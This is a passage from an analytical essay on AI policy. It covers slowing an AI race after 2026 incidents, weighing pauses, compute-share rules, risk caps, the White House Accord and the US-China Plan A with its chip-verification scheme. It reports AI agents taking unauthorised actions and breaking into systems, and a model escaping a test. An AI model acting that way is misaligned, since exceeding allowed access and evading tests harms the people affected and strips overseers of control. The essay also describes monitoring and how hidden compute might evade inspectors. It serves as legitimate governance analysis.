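The backlash is the hardest condition to judge. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. But the poll didn't separate AI from data centres, which people may oppose because they use electricity and water. Within the industry, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network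 told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now.

Some of the response had also begun before July. Axios points out that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and that alarm had been building since the company announced Claude Mythos in April. The break-ins probably made more people willing to sign the letter, but they didn't cause all of the concern that followed.

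The warning did not lead to a lasting slowdown. The two OpenAI pauses lasted a total of 25 days. At the rate of learning in Gan's model, 25 extra days of safety research across the whole industry would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe only to about 72.5%. The real pauses applied to one company at a time, though OpenAI may have learned more than usual from attacking its own systems. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI accepts the September pause set it back against competitors.

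The warning did change how developers test and monitor their models. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. It shelved a model that did not stay within its limits, and in late November its leaders proposed common limits on superintelligence. The test would predict a weaker response, since the event clearly met only three of the eight conditions. It may be a reasonable guide to whether people will halt AI development, but it is too strict for judging whether they will take any useful action.

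It is also early, and the Senate's last burst of concern about AI, in 2023, was not enough to produce law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that it led to nine private forums with heavy access for technology executives. Several bills with support from both parties then stalled. They put part of the blame on the closed doors, while Chuck Schumer, who organised the forums, blamed Republicans.

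### Three earlier disasters

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died in the accident, and little radiation escaped, but the response was large. The federal regulator stopped licensing new reactors for a time, and a presidential commission blamed poor training and weak regulation as well as faulty equipment. By the end of the year the industry had set up its own body to inspect plants. But orders for new reactors had already been falling, so the accident explains only part of the later decline of nuclear power in America.

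This case suggests that a modest harm can be enough to change an industry's course. But the regulator already had the power to withhold licences from every company. Most American electricity companies were also local monopolies, so one that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. AI companies have no regulator with that power, and they can lose customers to rivals.

The Apollo programme is a better comparison for a race. In January 1967, while NASA was competing with the Soviet Union to reach the Moon, a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a rehearsal. NASA flew no astronauts for about 20 months and still landed first, in July 1969. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that NASA could recover because its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including worn wiring, flammable materials and a cabin full of pure oxygen.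 AI developers, by contrast, usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

The contrast is fair but slightly overstated. OpenAI and METR traced much of the July break-in to faults in the tests and training, which a company can fix without understanding every part of the model. But it can't yet inspect the model's internals to confirm that the tendency is gone.

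NASA's circumstances also made restraint easier. NASA ran the whole American programme, so no domestic rival could overtake it during the pause. The fire had killed its own astronauts and endangered its goal, so it needed a safe spacecraft to win the race to the Moon. An AI developer can win its race while exposing other people to much of the danger.

Covid shows that even a much greater harm may not lead to a change of course. Before the pandemic, some experts warned that research to make viruses more dangerous could cause a pandemic through a laboratory leak. Scientists still disagree about whether a leak caused Covid, but *Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a small chance should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few researchers do. In August 2025 such research was continuing in most of the world, and opinion on it had become more politically divided.

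Governments responded strongly to Covid, closing schools and paying for vaccines, but did much less to prevent the next pandemic. After an AI disaster, they could likewise spend heavily on repairing the damage and show little interest in its cause. The dispute over Covid's origin also supports the worry in *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* that people who rely on separate sources of information will not receive the same warning.

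### When harm has led to recovery

After both Three Mile Island and the Apollo 1 fire, people could investigate the cause, and an organisation with authority over the work could stop it until repairs were made. Stopping did not let a competitor win. Both disasters were also small enough that engineers and officials could still deal with them. Two famous cases can't prove that these conditions are necessary, but they fit what the race models would predict.

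Having a policy ready also helps, though people may apply it to the wrong problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to remove Iraq's government used the shock to do so, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Similarly, AI safety advocates could use an unrelated scare to pass a good law, and people who want a faster AI race could use a warning about AI to speed it up.

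In 2026 OpenAI could find many of the causes of the break-in and stop its own work, but nobody had clear authority to make every competitor pause too. Broadband Breakfast points out that the AI Kill Switch Act, the policy prepared for the next incident, excludes incidents during structured testing, where the July break-in began, and covers only systems that developers offer to others. If Congress passes the bill unchanged, a developer whose unreleased model escapes from a test might not have to report it.

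## Ways to slow the race once it is under way

After the July break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work, but nobody could make their rivals do the same. In Gan's model, limiting every developer lowers the risk more than one developer slowing down alone. If one of three racing developers cuts its capability research from 50% of its computing power to 5%, its rivals ease off slightly, to 44%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. If it practically stops that research, the chance falls only to 57%, because the other two still spend 35% of their computing power on it. If a rule holds all three to 5%, the chance falls to 40%.

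But rivals might instead respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up, as they do in the same model when the commercial prize is somewhat smaller. A promise by all three to slow down would not last, because each would gain by breaking it. Slowing the race therefore seems to need a rule that binds everyone.

### Four rules for American developers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways the American government could slow American AI companies. The group worked them out in about a week and calls them tentative.

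The simplest way to slow the race is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training new models. Auditors working inside each company would check this, though whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. But a company could stockpile training data beforehand, and its staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. The rule would also stop safety research that needs computing power, and in Gan's model losing that research makes a pause much less useful. The AI Futures Project sees a full pause mainly as a stopgap.

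A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of each company's computing power, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of anything they counted as safety work. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would be paying for discoveries that its rivals got for free. Auditors would check the shares and check that companies did not train on customers' data or buy training data from outside AI systems.

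The weak point is that companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid publishing them, so the research might reveal little about the strongest models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting the safety share at about 5%, allowing some exceptions to publication, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI is improving slowly, the rule would slow research only a little, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, but in a fast takeoff it would slow research a great deal. People who doubt there will be a fast takeoff therefore have less reason to object. The rule would also delay the moment when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor, and the public would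 often get a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it for AI research. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety work would be useful, but companies could hide capability research in them.

### A cap on risk

The AI Futures Project prefers a rule that limits risk directly. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk that a company's plans create over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to keep the risk below a maximum. In the example behind Gan's 40% figure, three companies each create an average risk of about 1% a month.

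That example works only for a short takeoff. If three companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe a month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. If the cap lengthened the takeoff to 30 months, as hoped, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 59%. Keeping the total to 40% over that period would require a limit of about 0.6% a month.

Either limit is extremely high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that rate. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, but thinks even 1% might be hard to achieve when AI is changing so quickly.

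A cap on risk would reward a company for anything that made its work safer. The company could use a less efficient model whose reasoning people can read, or withdraw a model that had misbehaved, and then advance faster when the evidence was good. But nobody can measure the risk directly. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Allotting shares of computing power would be cruder, but cheating would be easier to detect. A monthly cap might also give companies too little reason to do safety research whose benefits come years later.

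### Saving most of the delay for late in the takeoff

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap partly because it would slow companies down mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when haste is most dangerous and AI can help more with safety. Fixed shares of computing power would add most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak. A good cap would also make a company withdraw a dangerous system, which removes the main drawback of a late pause in Gan's model.

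But waiting is politically risky, because a government might change its mind, or take so long to agree that AI has automated coding that companies have already passed more dangerous milestones. The project's members therefore want strict limits to begin at about the time AI automates coding. Their median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today, but all want to start practising now, for example with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

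### What shares of computing power could achieve

Gan did not test the AI Futures Project's 70% and 25% shares together, but his formulas allow it. The last column of the table gives the chance of catastrophe.

| What developers do | Computing power for capability research | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Race without a rule | 50% | 75% |
| All spend 25% on safety, but choose their own research share | 75% | 53.6% |
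| All limit capability research to 5% and keep safety at 5% | 5% | 40% |
| All limit capability research to 5% and spend 25% on safety | 5% | About 12% |
| All spend 25% on safety and choose one research share together | Under 2% | 4.1% |

A safety minimum alone lowers the risk less than one might expect, because developers respond by racing harder. Once safety research makes speed less dangerous, they take computing power from customers and put everything they have left into capability research. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the same safety work would have lowered the risk to about 46%.

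The two minimums work much better together because the 70% share for customers prevents this response. The AI Futures Project expects safety research to improve capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would. That raises the 12% figure to about 19%, which is still far below 40%. These percentages depend on Gan's illustrative inputs, but the interaction is a good reason not to adopt a safety minimum alone.

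### Publishing every advance

A government could also reduce the reward for speed. If every developer published each discovery about AI capability immediately, all of them would always work from the same frontier. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest for the prize. Each developer's research would also make everyone's systems more dangerous, including its own, so it would have to take the whole danger into account. Gan shows that developers acting separately would then choose the same slow pace as they would if they decided together.

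In practice, publication would fall well short of this. If a company publishes three months late, it keeps a three-month lead, so companies would still race to some extent. A company can also keep its best work secret, and foreign rivals can use what it does publish. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would not have the same effect, because safety work is the only work they require companies to publish.

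### The White House Accord

The American government has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

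- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the rest

The accord sets no penalties for companies that break their commitments and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

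Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could make companies take more care, but in his model, even if every company had a safety share of 25%, the danger would stay above 50%. The accord mentions the possibility of writing the four layers into law. This would make them compulsory, but each company could still choose its speed.

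Supporters can reasonably argue that the accord is useful in another way. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed at the signing that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that developers now do much of the testing of their own models, so an outside evaluator adds a check they can't provide. Such a check might have caught the impossible tasks and missed alarms behind the July break-ins. Auditors who already knew the companies could also enforce a later speed limit, and they would help with all four of the AI Futures Project's rules. But the accord sets no common test method and does not require companies to publish the results, so outsiders may find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a lenient one.

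Some rules are already binding, but they don't limit the speed of AI development either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't comply.

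### How long America could slow down alone

The main argument against an American speed limit is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and research. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese companies too.

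Security at American AI companies is also too weak to keep out a determined state. If these companies rush to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately, so a company that slowed down and improved its security could end up with a larger lead over China. This is plausible, but it depends on companies using the extra time to improve security.

Even on these assumptions, the United States could gain only about a year. The minimum shares in Gan's model would use up that year, since the takeoff period lasts about 33 months instead of 18 when capability research gets 5% of computing power. A longer delay would need China's agreement.

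### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended such an agreement, called Plan A, in the form of a story. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how two countries that distrust each other could make the deal work:

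1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them.
2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records help with the rest. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.

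According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, training stops everywhere while the two governments negotiate, then resumes under a shared limit on capability that both countries raise together. Companies have to publish how they train their models, which is close to the full publication in Gan's model. Because the agreement includes China, this requirement also deals with part of the problem of foreign rivals. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the aim as letting each country take the time it needs without fearing that the other will cut corners.

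In the mid-2030s development stops again, at AI about as capable as the best human experts. People keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. The pause gives people years in Carlsmith's sweet spot. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

Plan A also has to deal with the computing power that builds up during a slowdown. If the agreement collapsed after several years, both sides might have ten or a hundred times as many chips and could race much faster than before. Under the plan, each country would therefore be able to destroy the other's newer data centres if the deal broke down, an arrangement Plan A calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

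### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would need to know that a data centre was serving customers and not secretly training a stronger model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network cables record the data passing between the chips. Inspectors then pick a few records at random and check them in a sealed environment, for example by rerunning the calculation to see whether it gives the same result.

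Inspectors can detect secret training by checking a small sample of calculations. If they check one in a million, and the training needs ten million forbidden calculations, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 22,000. But this works only if the recording devices keep accurate records and inspectors can recognise forbidden work.

The first devices would cost a few billion dollars, and the equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Most of the technology isn't ready. Developing it should take one or two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet.

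### The authors' own odds

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply only a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe, though it might also avoid catastrophe in other ways.

A 15% risk is still much lower than the AI Futures Project's 40% for a good domestic cap. Spread over ten years, the 15% is about 0.14% a month for the whole world, compared with about 3% a month for three American companies at the example limit. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, whereas in the story the international deal comes first.

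### Secret projects and better algorithms

The most obvious way to break the deal is to hide some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China or the United States hid 1.5% of its chips, a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan doesn't call for waiting much longer than a decade. Another is that arms agreements tend to collapse eventually.

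However, a hidden project would be faster than its small share of chips suggests. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a project with 1.5% of the chips would work about 12% as fast as one with all of them. It could also copy whatever the open projects published.

Spreading a secret training run over ordinary computers would be harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. Plan A estimates that training a leading model this way would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many to recruit in secret.

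A breakthrough could change that estimate. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argues that open research will probably produce an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware, and that controlling data centres would then not help. The critic wants governments to restrict AI research, as they once restricted knowledge of radar, and to imprison researchers who reveal it.

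One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan does try to slow the discovery of better algorithms, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant said secrecy might leave the American and Chinese governments both with the dangerous algorithm, each able to use it without the other knowing. These are good replies to the proposal for secrecy, but they don't remove the danger of a breakthrough. Plan A is safest if progress continues to need huge numbers of chips, which nobody can guarantee.

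### Who would decide, and what they could see

Friedman argues that Plan A confuses inspectors' ability to report violations with the power to make a government stay in the agreement, which they don't have. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar complaint about how the two countries would settle disputes. When they disagree in the story about whether a new training method is safe, the two presidents bargain and threaten until they reach a compromise. A government might well refuse to let a rival cripple its economy without clearer rules for settling disputes.

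The threat of destruction may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. A country whose economy depended less on AI could gain by destroying both sides' data centres. In response to the critique, a co-author argued that countries would do better to muddle through with open research and this mutual threat than to carry on as they are, and invited critics to propose a better procedure. This reply defends the plan as an improvement, but it doesn't explain why both governments would sign.

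The plan could let the governments monitor their own people. If most work and conversation goes through AI, officials who can read the traffic in every data centre can see almost everything. The plan protects some private use by forbidding companies to keep records of it. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the strongest protection covers the equivalent of 100,000 high-end chips worldwide, while the limit for use with no such protection is the equivalent of 100 billion. The plan would also ban more advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run privately.

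The same author replied that Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without the ban, and that a race would concentrate power even more. In a race, the author argued, a few companies or officials would control the strongest AI in secret, whereas under Plan A many companies in several countries would have it and everyone could see how they trained it. A critic answered that governments could adopt the inspections and drop the privacy. This is probably the most serious objection, because the two governments would gain by doing so and the plan gives neither a reason to stop the other.

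### Why either side would agree

Plan A assumes that China would accept a deal because it was losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts this, since China leads in batteries, robots and electricity and may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI will ruin it. The author replies that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But each country would then want a deal most when the other wanted it least, so the best time might be when neither was sure of winning.

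Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a stricter agreement, in which the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, restricts dangerous research and halts further advances until they are safe. People could keep using today's safe applications. One Plan A author calls a long halt like this a serious option that "might even be better than Plan A". It would avoid the risks of building human-level AI in the 2030s, but it would have to last longer, and cheating would get easier as chips and algorithms improved.
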